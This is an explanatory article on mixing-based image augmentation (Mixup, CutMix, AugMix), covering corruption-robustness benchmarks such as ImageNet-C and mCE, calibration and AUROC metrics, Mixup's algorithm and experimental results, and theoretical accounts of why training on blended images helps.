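# Mixing-based image augmentation: Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and robustness to changed images

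## What is mixing-based augmentation, and how is robustness measured?

Mixing-based augmentation trains image classifiers on combined images. Mixup and CutMix combine two different photographs, say of a dog and a cat, and train the classifier to predict both classes in proportion to their share of the image. AugMix combines several altered copies of one photograph and keeps its label. All three methods date from 2017 to 2019. Their accuracy is similar on ordinary test photographs but differs widely on noisy, blurred or foggy ones.

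An image classifier takes an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each class it has learned. In a neural network, the last step is usually the softmax, which turns each class's raw score z_k into a probability: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and that probability is the network's confidence. Training requires labelled images. Each label is normally a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. The cross-entropy loss, −Σ_k y_k log p_k, compares the label y with the output p. For a one-hot label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, so a probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss.

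Most of the experiments use photographs from ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images of only 32 × 32 pixels, in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

Data augmentation enlarges a training set by adding altered copies of its images. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after being mirrored or slightly cropped, so the altered copy keeps the original label. Nearly every modern image classifier is trained with mirroring and cropping, and the "standard" or "baseline" model in a robustness paper usually uses only these two augmentations.

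Clean error is the share of mistakes a model makes on the ordinary test set, which comes from the same source as the training images. A model with low clean error can still make many mistakes on changed images. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) report in *AugMix* that ImageNet models of the time had an error of 22% on the ordinary test set and 64% on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images with noise, blur, weather effects and compression added.

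### Two kinds of mixing

Image mixing, the kind found in Mixup and CutMix, takes two training images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂. Park, Yun and Chun (2022), in *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation*, wrote the whole family as one formula:

mixed image = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

mixed label = λ y₁ + (1 − λ) y₂

The mask M is an array with one entry per pixel, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. An entry of 1 takes that pixel from the first image, 0 takes it from the second, and a value between them blends the two. The mixing coefficient λ is the first image's share of the mix, so the mask's entries must average to λ. Training draws a new λ each time, usually from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When the mixing strength α is 1, every λ is equally likely, while an α near 0 leaves most images almost unmixed.

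Mixup sets every entry of M to λ. With λ = 0.75, a pixel with brightness 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture gets a brightness of 175, and both animals are visible, as in a double exposure. CutMix fills M with zeros and ones so that one image supplies a rectangle and the other supplies the rest. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, a 112 × 112 cat patch covers a quarter of the area, and the same pixel would have brightness 100 inside the patch or 200 outside it. Both mixed images are labeled three quarters dog and one quarter cat.

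That label changes which predictions give a low loss. A network that assigns 0.75 to dog and 0.25 to cat has a cross-entropy loss of 0.56 on this image. One that assigns 0.99 to dog and 0.01 to cat has a loss of 1.16, although its top answer is the majority class. With a mixed label, the loss rises once the network's confidence in a class exceeds that class's share of the label, whereas with a one-hot label, more confidence in the right class always lowers the loss.

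Augmentation mixing starts from a single image. AugMix makes altered copies of it (for example, rotated, shifted or reduced to fewer colour levels), averages the copies with random weights, and then averages the result with the original. The blend may look strange, but the label stays one-hot because everything in the blend came from that image. Augmentation mixing therefore produces odd-looking examples within one class, rather than the examples between classes that image mixing produces.

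A few later methods fall between the two. PixMix, for example, blends a training photograph with pictures such as fractals. The photograph keeps its label because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

### Corruptions: ImageNet-C, CIFAR-C and mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images:

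- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the 50,000 images. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the CIFAR test images.

Some corruptions are simply harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and a plain average would mix the two together. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divided by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For each corruption type c,

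CE_c = (sum of the model's errors over five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's errors over the same five)

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. In an invented example with two corruption types, the model's five error rates under noise add up to 300 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 400, so CE is 75%. The sums under brightness are 150 and 300, so CE is 50%. The mCE is therefore 62.5%, while the model's average error rate over the ten conditions is 45%.

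An mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's error, but it is easy to mistake for the share of wrong answers. The 64% quoted above may be an mCE, since Hendrycks and Dietterich reported mCEs of 62.2% and 66.4% for networks with clean errors of 21.0% and 22.9%. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured the error of ResNet-50, the 50-layer network that most of this literature uses, without dividing by AlexNet's error, and got 58.1%. The drop in accuracy is severe whether the 64% is an mCE or a plain error rate.

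Because of the division by AlexNet's error, the same reduction in a model's error can also lower CE by different amounts. In the invented case, removing ten points of summed error lowers CE by 2.5 points under noise and by 3.3 under brightness, because AlexNet made fewer errors under brightness.

A model can also improve its mCE just by being more accurate overall. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error before dividing, so it compares how much corruption raises each network's error. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its clean error was also lower (23.9% against 43.5%), and corruption raised its error slightly more than AlexNet's.

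On the CIFAR sets, papers normally average the raw error over corruption types and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Some still call the result mCE, as *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) does. A CIFAR "mCE" of 30% therefore means that 30% of answers are wrong, while an ImageNet-C mCE of 30% is relative to AlexNet's error.

### Stability, unfamiliar corruptions and renditions

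ImageNet-P, from the same work as ImageNet-C, measures how stable predictions are as an image gradually changes. It has ten kinds of change, such as sliding a picture sideways one pixel at a time, and each sequence has more than 30 frames. The flip probability is the chance that the predicted class changes from one frame to the next (for noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead). Dividing it by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate, and the average over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate (mFR). In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% on gradually rescaled pictures. A low flip rate does not show that a classifier is accurate, since one that gave every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero.

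Mintun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten more corruption types, chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C but to be about as hard for a standard model. It tests whether a gain on ImageNet-C carries over to other kinds of corruption. Results are usually reported as raw error.

ImageNet-R departs further from ordinary photographs than corrupted images do. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them mainly from Flickr and had paid annotators and then graduate students check them. ImageNet's own annotators had been told to collect only photographs, so renditions are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet. Testers restrict the predictions to the 200 classes, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on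 Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes, and compare the results with those on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions. Unlike ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R has no matching original for each picture, so the gap reflects differences in subject and composition as well as in style.

### Confidence: calibration error and AUROC

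A classifier that fails on a foggy image does less harm if its confidence also falls. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard definition of calibration, under which 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. To measure miscalibration, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The RMS calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root.

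Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14, or 14%. The RMS error is √(0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.20²) = 0.148, or 14.8%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE. In practice, ECE commonly uses 15 bins of equal width, while the AugMix experiments used bins of 100 predictions each for RMS error.

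Neither measure distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence, and a more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily score better on either. For example, a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes, with about 10% confidence each time, is almost perfectly calibrated.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a different task, in which a detector must recognize inputs that belong to none of the trained classes, such as a house number shown to an animal classifier. (Many papers also call corrupted images "out-of-distribution", but a foggy photo of a dog still belongs to a trained class.) The detector needs a score that is high for familiar inputs and low for foreign ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the classifier's confidence as that score and evaluated it by AUROC, the area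 under the curve of true positives against false positives. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two foreign ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it does depend on which foreign images the tester picks. The PixMix experiments averaged it over seven sources, from random noise to photographs of places.

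### Why the test corruptions must stay out of training

ImageNet-C is meant to stand in for unforeseen corruptions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on its 15 corruption types, and to disclose it if they did. Training on Gaussian noise can lower the error on Gaussian noise, but that would show little about how a network handles other corruptions. Earlier work they reviewed had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types. For tuning, they supplied four separate corruptions: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

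AugMix follows the rule by excluding contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and cut-out operations from its list and by using no noise or blur. But removing exact matches may not be enough. Mintun and colleagues pointed out that overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect very like motion blur, and that the four spare corruptions resemble the test set too closely to be an independent check.

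The rule largely no longer works for models trained on pictures scraped from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found noisy, blurred and compressed images in LAION, a web collection used to train large vision models. A high ImageNet-C score from such a model may therefore reflect exposure to the same kinds of damage during training. Their replacement test uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding an image as a mosaic of other pictures. The problem does not apply in the same way to networks trained only on ImageNet, and most of the mixing experiments use those or networks trained on CIFAR. New methods are also still tested on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, for instance in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

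### Why mCE figures from different papers do not line up

Papers report different mCEs for the plain ResNet-50 trained without special augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported 76.7%, the AugMix paper 80.6% and the PixMix paper 78.2%, all with the same clean error of 23.9%. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) lists 82.4% for its own standard ImageNet model, whose clean error was about 25%. The first three values span 3.9 points, and many published gains are no larger than that. A new method with an mCE of 75% would improve on those three by 1.7 to 5.6 points, depending on the baseline.

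Papers differ in their training schedules and sometimes in their test images. The official ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, but Mintun and colleagues corrupted images in memory. They warned that this choice can change results, especially for fine-grained corruptions.

The divisor in mCE can also differ between studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do", which is true within one study. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, replaces AlexNet with Gemma-3-12B on one question set and Molmo2-8B on another, and averages over 49 corruption types. Qwen3-VL-30B gets an mCE of 62.9% on the first set and 89.0% on the second, and neither number is comparable with a ResNet-50's 76.7%. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) found evaluation practice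 so inconsistent that they released a common testing framework. Without one, it is safer to compare a method with the baseline that the same researchers trained and tested in the same way.

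## How does Mixup work, and what does it gain on ordinary test images?

Training is meant to produce a classifier f with a low average loss on all the images it might meet. If P is the distribution of those images and their labels, that average is the expected risk:

R(f) = ∫ ℓ(f(x), y) dP(x, y)

Nobody knows P, so ordinary training minimises the average loss over the n training examples instead:

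R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It treats the training images as the only possible images, each with probability 1/n, and does not constrain f on any others. A network with enough weights can bring the empirical risk close to zero by memorising the n training labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (*mixup*, 2017) proposed their method as a remedy for this, building on an idea from 2000.

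### From single points to neighbourhoods

Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each training point with a small cloud of points around it, its vicinity. The vicinal risk is the average loss over these clouds:

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ_i ∫ ℓ(f(x), y_i) dP_i(x)

Here P_i is the distribution of points around x_i. The simplest choice is a Gaussian of width σ, which means adding random noise to each image and keeping its label. When σ = 0, no noise is added and the method reduces to ERM.

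For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b with squared error, the integral has an exact answer. The noise averages to zero, so only its variance survives:

R_vic(f) = (1/n) Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + σ²‖w‖²

This is ridge regression, a much older method that penalises large weights. In this case, training on noisy copies is equivalent to penalising steep functions. Mirroring, shifting and rotating images also fit the scheme, with vicinities that extend in the direction of the permitted change.

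The experiments in 2000 were small. On a breast cancer dataset with ten training examples, a standard linear classifier (a hard-margin support vector machine) had an error of 11.3%. Using Gaussian vicinities of one fixed width reduced the error to 10.8%, and adapting the width to each example reduced it to 9.6%.

All of these vicinities keep the original label. Someone therefore has to know which changes leave the class intact, and the training examples say nothing about the space between classes. Mixup's vicinity stretches from each example towards the others, and the label changes along with the image:

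x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Using Mixup's formula requires no knowledge of what the data depict. As the mixing strength α approaches 0, the method reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM). Zhang and colleagues argued that a network trained with Mixup behaves more linearly between examples, so its predictions oscillate less. Later theory has supported this explanation but also complicated it.

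### The algorithm

In practice, one training step goes as follows:

1. Load a minibatch, say 128 images with their one-hot labels.
2. Make a shuffled copy of it, keeping each label with its image.
3. Draw one λ from Beta(α, α).
4. Blend each image with the image in the same position in the copy, and do the same with the labels.
5. Run the blended batch through the network once, compute the cross-entropy loss and update the weights.

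The code that Zhang and colleagues printed loads two separate minibatches, but they found that mixing a single minibatch with a shuffled copy of itself works equally well and halves the reading from disk. The network trains on the blended images instead of the originals, so it does no extra passes. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, timed the mixing at 0.73 milliseconds for a batch of 128. On average, a random shuffle leaves one image per batch in its old position, and that image stays unmixed. There is no mixing at test time.

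Take λ = 0.7, with a dog as the first image and a cat as the second. A pixel with red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 60) in the dog picture and (100, 40, 220) in the cat picture becomes (170, 96, 108). If the network outputs 0.6 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.2 for everything else, the loss is

−0.7 log 0.6 − 0.3 log 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84

This loss also equals 0.7 times the loss for the label "dog" plus 0.3 times the loss for the label "cat", and many programs compute it that way. The gradient of the loss with respect to each class's raw score is the predicted probability minus the target, which gives −0.1 for dog, −0.1 for cat and a total of +0.2 for the other classes. The update therefore pushes the dog and cat scores up equally and the rest down.

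If a mixed image's label is 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for another, a model that predicts exactly those values still has a cross-entropy loss of 0.61. Training loss is therefore much higher with Mixup than in ordinary training, and this doesn't indicate a problem.

### The original results

Zhang and colleagues trained several convolutional networks on ImageNet with and without Mixup. These networks slide small filters across the image. The table gives the percentage of validation images for which the network's top answer was wrong. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

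| Network | Epochs | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 90 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 200 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 90 | 21.2 | 20.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 200 | 21.3 | 20.1 |

The first gain, 0.2 points, is weak evidence on its own because it is only about 100 of the 50,000 validation images and its baseline came from another group's paper. The 200-epoch gain of 1.5 points is about 750 images, and the same team trained both networks. The additional 110 epochs improved the Mixup version of ResNet-50 by 1.2 points but did not improve the ordinarily trained version. At 90 epochs, the larger networks also gained more from Mixup than ResNet-50 did.

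Mixup reduced the error by a larger fraction on the CIFAR datasets. With α = 1 and 200 epochs of training, it lowered the error of an 18-layer network (PreAct ResNet-18) from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10. It lowered the error of two larger networks by about two percentage points on CIFAR-100 and one on CIFAR-10.

Mixup can make a small network less accurate. In a test on one-second recordings of spoken commands, blending the spectrograms cut VGG-11's error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised the error of LeNet, a much smaller network, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

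### How strongly to mix, and what to mix

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues recommended an α between 0.1 and 0.4. Larger values led to underfitting, meaning the network no longer fit even its training images well. On CIFAR-10, however, training error on the unmixed images stayed very low even when every training image was an equal blend of two. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that networks with more capacity would tolerate a larger α.

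The values of α are hard to interpret without knowing how much mixing they cause. The average share of the fainter image follows from the Beta distribution:

| α | Average share of the fainter image | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 2017 |
| 0.4 | 16% | ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet, 2017 |
| 0.8 | 23% | many vision transformers, 2025–2026 |
| 1 | 25% | CIFAR, 2017 |
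| 32 | 45% | CIFAR-10 with half the labels randomised, 2017 |

With α = 0.2, the fainter image makes up less than 5% of the blend in about 58% of draws, so most training images look almost normal. With α = 1, this happens in 10% of draws.

Blending three or more images gave no further gain in preliminary tests and took more computation. Comparisons on CIFAR-10 then tested which parts of the method matter. Each variant was trained with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the lower of the two errors is reported here. Ordinary training had an error of 5.18%, and Mixup had 4.24%. Blending only images of the same class removed the gain (5.23%), as did blending across classes but keeping the label of the dominant image (5.17%).

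Softening the labels without blending the images did little either. Label smoothing, which moves a small fixed part of each label to the wrong classes, gave a test error of 5.02% at best, and combining it with blended images gave 4.98%. Gaussian noise, the vicinity used in 2000, gave 5.04% at its weakest setting and did worse than ordinary training at stronger ones. On this dataset, the full gain required blending images across classes and mixing their labels in the same proportions. It also required choosing partners at random, since picking them from each image's 200 nearest neighbours gave 4.98%.

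### Training with wrong labels

If ERM leads to memorisation, Mixup should help most when some training labels are wrong, because memorising those does harm. Zhang and colleagues replaced 20%, 50% or 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and left the test labels unchanged. With 50% random labels, the final test error was 44.6% for ERM and 12.7% for Mixup with α = 32.

In training, the ordinary network reproduced almost all of the random labels, with an error of only 0.64% on them. The Mixup network failed to reproduce 85.7% of them, which is the desired result, and still fitted the genuine labels with an error of 5.8%. Learning a random label for one fixed image is easier than learning the right proportions when that image is blended with a different one each time.

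Comparing final errors somewhat overstates Mixup's advantage. Ordinary training reached a test error of 18.8% before the network began to memorise, so stopping then would have avoided most of the later rise in error. Mixup's best error was 11.3%, which is 7.5 points lower than ordinary training's best, whereas the gap between final errors is 32 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, ended at 15.5%, and dropout combined with Mixup ended at 10.9%.

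### Mixup in current training recipes

Mixup, usually combined with CutMix, is now a routine part of training vision transformers, which are networks that divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. *ViT-5*, an updated transformer design by Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), uses Mixup with α = 0.8 and CutMix with α = 1 in the main training of 400 to 800 epochs and in a short fine-tuning stage. Its base model reaches 84.2% accuracy on ImageNet. The older design it improves on reached 83.8% with much the same training recipe, so the difference reflects the architecture, not Mixup.

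*Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (2025), which covers convolutional networks as well as transformers, uses the same pair of values. So does the fine-tuning recipe of *Masked Swingers* (2026), where each batch gets one method or the other with equal probability. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) uses a milder setting, α = 0.2, to train a tiny transformer for 300 epochs.

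Practice varies more for convolutional networks. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) note in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that the best image classifiers distributed with the PyTorch library use both Mixup and CutMix. In the main experiments of *The Shape of Events* (2026), however, only one large convolutional network and the smaller network trained to imitate it use them, while the ResNets and several others do not.

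Applied studies vary in the same way. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026), a waste-sorting study, mixes about half of its batches. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) compares a recipe that uses Mixup with α = 0.4 to one without Mixup.

Habit could explain some of this, so controlled comparisons are more informative. In *TreemapMix*, Bassam, Garbers and colleagues (2026) trained four vision transformers on ImageNet for 110 epochs with strong single-image augmentation, and then again with Mixup (α = 0.8) applied to every batch. The table gives accuracy in percent, with network sizes from Hugging Face's *Searching for Better ViT Baselines*.

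| Network | Weights (millions) | No mixing | Mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Wee | 13 | 77.9 | 76.2 | −1.7 |
| ViT-Little | 23 | 79.4 | 78.6 | −0.8 |
| ViT-Medium | 39 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Betwixt | 60 | 80.3 | 80.8 | +0.6 |

These are averages over three runs, and at both ends of the table the change is well outside the variation between runs. Longer training also helped, though the 320-epoch runs cover only Mixup and CutMix together. For ViT-Little, the combination's loss of 0.6 points at 110 epochs became a gain of 0.6 at 320, and for ViT-Wee the loss shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6. As in 2017, mixing worked better with larger networks and longer training. All four networks used the same settings, so a smaller α might have avoided the losses in the small ones.

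Nauen and colleagues found that Mixup improved accuracy in every case they tested on smaller datasets. They trained two transformers and two ResNets from scratch for 200 to 400 epochs on CIFAR-100 and two reduced versions of ImageNet. Mixup raised the transformers' average accuracy from 61.7% to 67.7% and the ResNets' from 72.1% to 74.1%. One of the transformers, DeiT-Ti, is smaller than ViT-Wee and still gained between four and seven points, so model size alone doesn't determine whether Mixup helps. The networks probably benefited because they saw far fewer different images, each many more times, and had more opportunity to memorise them.

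The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can matter even more. In *Muon in Vision Transformers*, Southworth, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing together to a training recipe that already had strong single-image augmentation. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, accuracy rose only from 65.2% to 66.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and fell from 71.0% to 63.6% on a collection of plant photographs. With Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole weight matrices at a time, the same three additions raised accuracy from 74.5% to 81.2% on the ImageNet subset and from 76.2% to 80.4% on the plant photographs. Without the strong single-image augmentation, they raised accuracy on the ImageNet subset by 7.5 points even with AdamW, which suggests that the two kinds of augmentation have partly the same effect. Because the three were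 added together, Mixup's effect cannot be separated from that of CutMix or label smoothing.

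## Why should training on blended images help at all?

Ordinary test sets don't contain blended images of dogs and cats, yet training on such blends lowers error on clean images in most of the experiments described so far. The original explanation was that Mixup makes a network behave more linearly between its training examples. This doesn't explain why linear behaviour should suit images, whose true classes do not change in proportion to pixel brightness. Later theorists have rewritten the Mixup loss in forms that are easier to interpret, or have studied what a network learns on a simplified dataset.

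### Shrunken examples plus noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, proved that the Mixup loss is the same as an ordinary training loss on altered examples with random noise added. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average image and the average label of the training set. Let θ be the share of the dominant image in a blend (the larger of λ and 1 − λ), and θ̄ its average. Then

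Mixup loss = (1/n) Σ_i E ℓ(f(x_i′ + δ_i), y_i′ + ε_i)

x_i′ = x̄ + θ̄(x_i − x̄)

y_i′ = ȳ + θ̄(y_i − ȳ)

where δ_i and ε_i are random and average to zero. The proof takes three steps:

1. A dog blended with a cat at λ = 0.3 is the same example as the cat blended with the dog at λ = 0.7. The Mixup loss counts every pair in both orders, and the Beta distribution is symmetric, so replacing λ with θ leaves the loss unchanged. Every blend now belongs to its dominant image x_i.
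2. Fix x_i and average its blends over all partners and all values of θ. The average partner is x̄, so the average blend is θ̄x_i + (1 − θ̄)x̄, which is x_i′. The labels average in the same way.
3. Call each blend's deviation from this average δ_i, and the label's deviation ε_i. Deviations from an average have mean zero.

This is exact. Each image and each label moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the mean, and then noise is added. The fraction is 1 − θ̄, the average share of the fainter image, which is 0.10 for α = 0.2 and 0.25 for α = 1. On CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the data, α = 1 turns a one-hot label into 0.775 for the right class and 0.025 for each of the other nine, before noise.

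Label shrinking is label smoothing, and it makes predictions less certain. For linear classifiers, Carratino and colleagues proved a lower bound on the average entropy of the predictions. Entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and ln 10 = 2.30 for an even spread over ten classes. With ten balanced classes and α = 1, label shrinking alone keeps the average entropy above 0.25 × 2.30 = 0.58. In their test with LeNet on CIFAR-10, Mixup gave less confident predictions than label smoothing, and ordinary training gave the most confident ones.

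The theorem also has a consequence that nobody had tested. A Mixup network learns to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, but at test time it receives full-strength images. Carratino and colleagues therefore shrank the test images by the same factor and stretched the outputs back:

prediction(x) = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + f(θ̄x + (1 − θ̄)x̄)/θ̄

With α = 0.5, this correction raised a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 77.66% to 77.80%. The gain is small, but accuracy also rose on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the correction always harmed networks trained without Mixup, as one would expect from the theorem. On ImageNet-C, however, it lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 47.2%, and on the corrupted CIFAR sets it did more harm as the corruption grew more severe. The theory covers only test images from the same source as the training images, so it cannot explain what Mixup does under corruption.

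Besides shrinking, the theorem includes correlated noise in the image and the label. Blending in a cat makes the picture more cat-like and moves the label towards cat by the same amount. When Carratino and colleagues expanded the loss to second order, this correlation produced a penalty on the difference between the network's slope and the slope of a linear regression fitted to the same data. Mixup therefore pulls slopes towards the best straight-line fit, whereas Gaussian noise with unchanged labels, the method from 2000, pulls them towards zero. The pull towards a straight-line fit gives a more exact meaning to "behaving linearly between examples". It may also explain why blending images without blending their labels gained nothing on CIFAR-10 in the 2017 experiments.

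### A penalty on steep and curved functions

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, independently arrived at a simpler expansion. The loss for a mixed label is a weighted sum of the losses for its two classes, so the average loss does not change if a 70% dog blend simply gets the label "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. Every blend can then carry a single ordinary label, and the Mixup loss becomes

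(1/n) Σ_i E ℓ(f(x_i + a(r − x_i)), y_i)

Here r is a random training image, and x_i moves a fraction a of the way towards it. The image with the larger share supplies the label more often, so a is usually small. Specifically, 1 − a follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution.

Expanding this in powers of a gives the ordinary loss plus three terms. With two classes, a raw score f and a predicted probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), they are

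R₁ = E[a] · mean_i (p_i − y_i) ∇f(x_i)·(x̄ − x_i)

R₂ = ½E[a²] · mean_i p_i(1 − p_i) E_r[(∇f(x_i)·(r − x_i))²]

R₃ = ½E[a²] · mean_i (p_i − y_i) E_r[(r − x_i)ᵀ ∇²f(x_i) (r − x_i)]

R₁ grows when, between the average image and a training example, the score changes steeply towards that example's class. R₂ penalises the squared slope towards other training images. It does not penalise slopes in directions along which the training images never differ, so Zhang, Deng and colleagues call the penalty data-adaptive. R₃ depends on curvature, weighted by the prediction error.

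The weight p(1 − p) in R₂ is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only about 0.01 at 99%, so the penalty on slopes nearly vanishes when a network makes confident predictions. Carratino and colleagues noticed that Mixup's softened labels counteract this by keeping predictions away from certainty, so the slope penalty stays active even on easy images.

To connect the penalty to test error, Zhang, Deng and colleagues used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match labels assigned by coin flips. A standard result for losses between 0 and 1 is that, with probability at least 1 − q,

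R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + 2 Rad + √(ln(1/q) / 2n)

where R is the expected risk, R_emp the training loss and Rad the complexity of the set of losses that the permitted functions can produce. A penalty on slopes rules out some functions and so reduces Rad. The linear case shows how. Take centred data with covariance Σ that span s dimensions. Leaving aside the weight p(1 − p), R₂ for a linear score w·x is proportional to wᵀΣw. The functions with wᵀΣw ≤ γ have a complexity of at most √(γs/n), so a penalty strong enough to quarter γ halves this limit. The limit depends on the dimensions that the data occupy, not on the number of pixels.

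A bound like this shows that Mixup can reduce overfitting, but not by how much. The true error may be far below the bound, and Mixup can also raise the training loss, which is part of the bound. *Why Mixup Improves the Model Performance* (2020) compares Rademacher complexity before and after Mixup and explicitly leaves open whether the bounds are tight.

A more basic weakness is that the expansion describes the function only very close to each training image, while Mixup often moves far away. With α = 1, the average a is one third, and a quarter of the blends lie more than halfway to the other image. With α = 0.2, the average is 0.14, and about 10% of the blends lie beyond halfway. Most networks also use ReLU units, which make the output piecewise linear in the pixels. The second derivative is then zero almost everywhere, so R₃ disappears, although the real function bends wherever the line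 to r crosses a boundary between pieces.

The approximation has nevertheless worked well in small tests. Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a two-layer ReLU network on "two moons", a set of points on two interlocking half-circles, and the approximate loss stayed close to the real one. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, dropping the curvature term because it made training unstable, and closely reproduced Mixup's training and test performance. Both tests were much smaller than training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Later work has extended the expansion to arbitrary masks and used it to bound the loss on adversarial examples.

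### Learning rare features

The expansions describe the loss but not the order in which a network learns features, which *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) examines. Suppose 95 of 100 car photographs show headlights and the other five show cars only from behind. Mirroring or rotating a headlight does not turn it into a tail light, so ordinary augmentation cannot make the rare feature common.

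The analysis covers a two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent on artificial images made of patches. Some patches contain a common or a rare feature, and the rest contain noise. Ordinary training provably fails to learn the rare features. Mixup blends the few images that have a rare feature with many that have a common one. This correlates the gradients for the two features, so fast learning of the common feature speeds up learning of the rare one until the rare feature outweighs the noise in test images. Similar proofs exist for CutMix and for Cutout, which blanks out part of an image.

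The same work reports that drawing separate, independent λ values for images and labels also gave substantial gains over ordinary training. This counts against the idea that Mixup works because image and label change together, but does not refute it, since the gains may still be smaller than those from standard Mixup. The theory also predicts that most of the benefit comes early in training, which is relevant to very long training runs.

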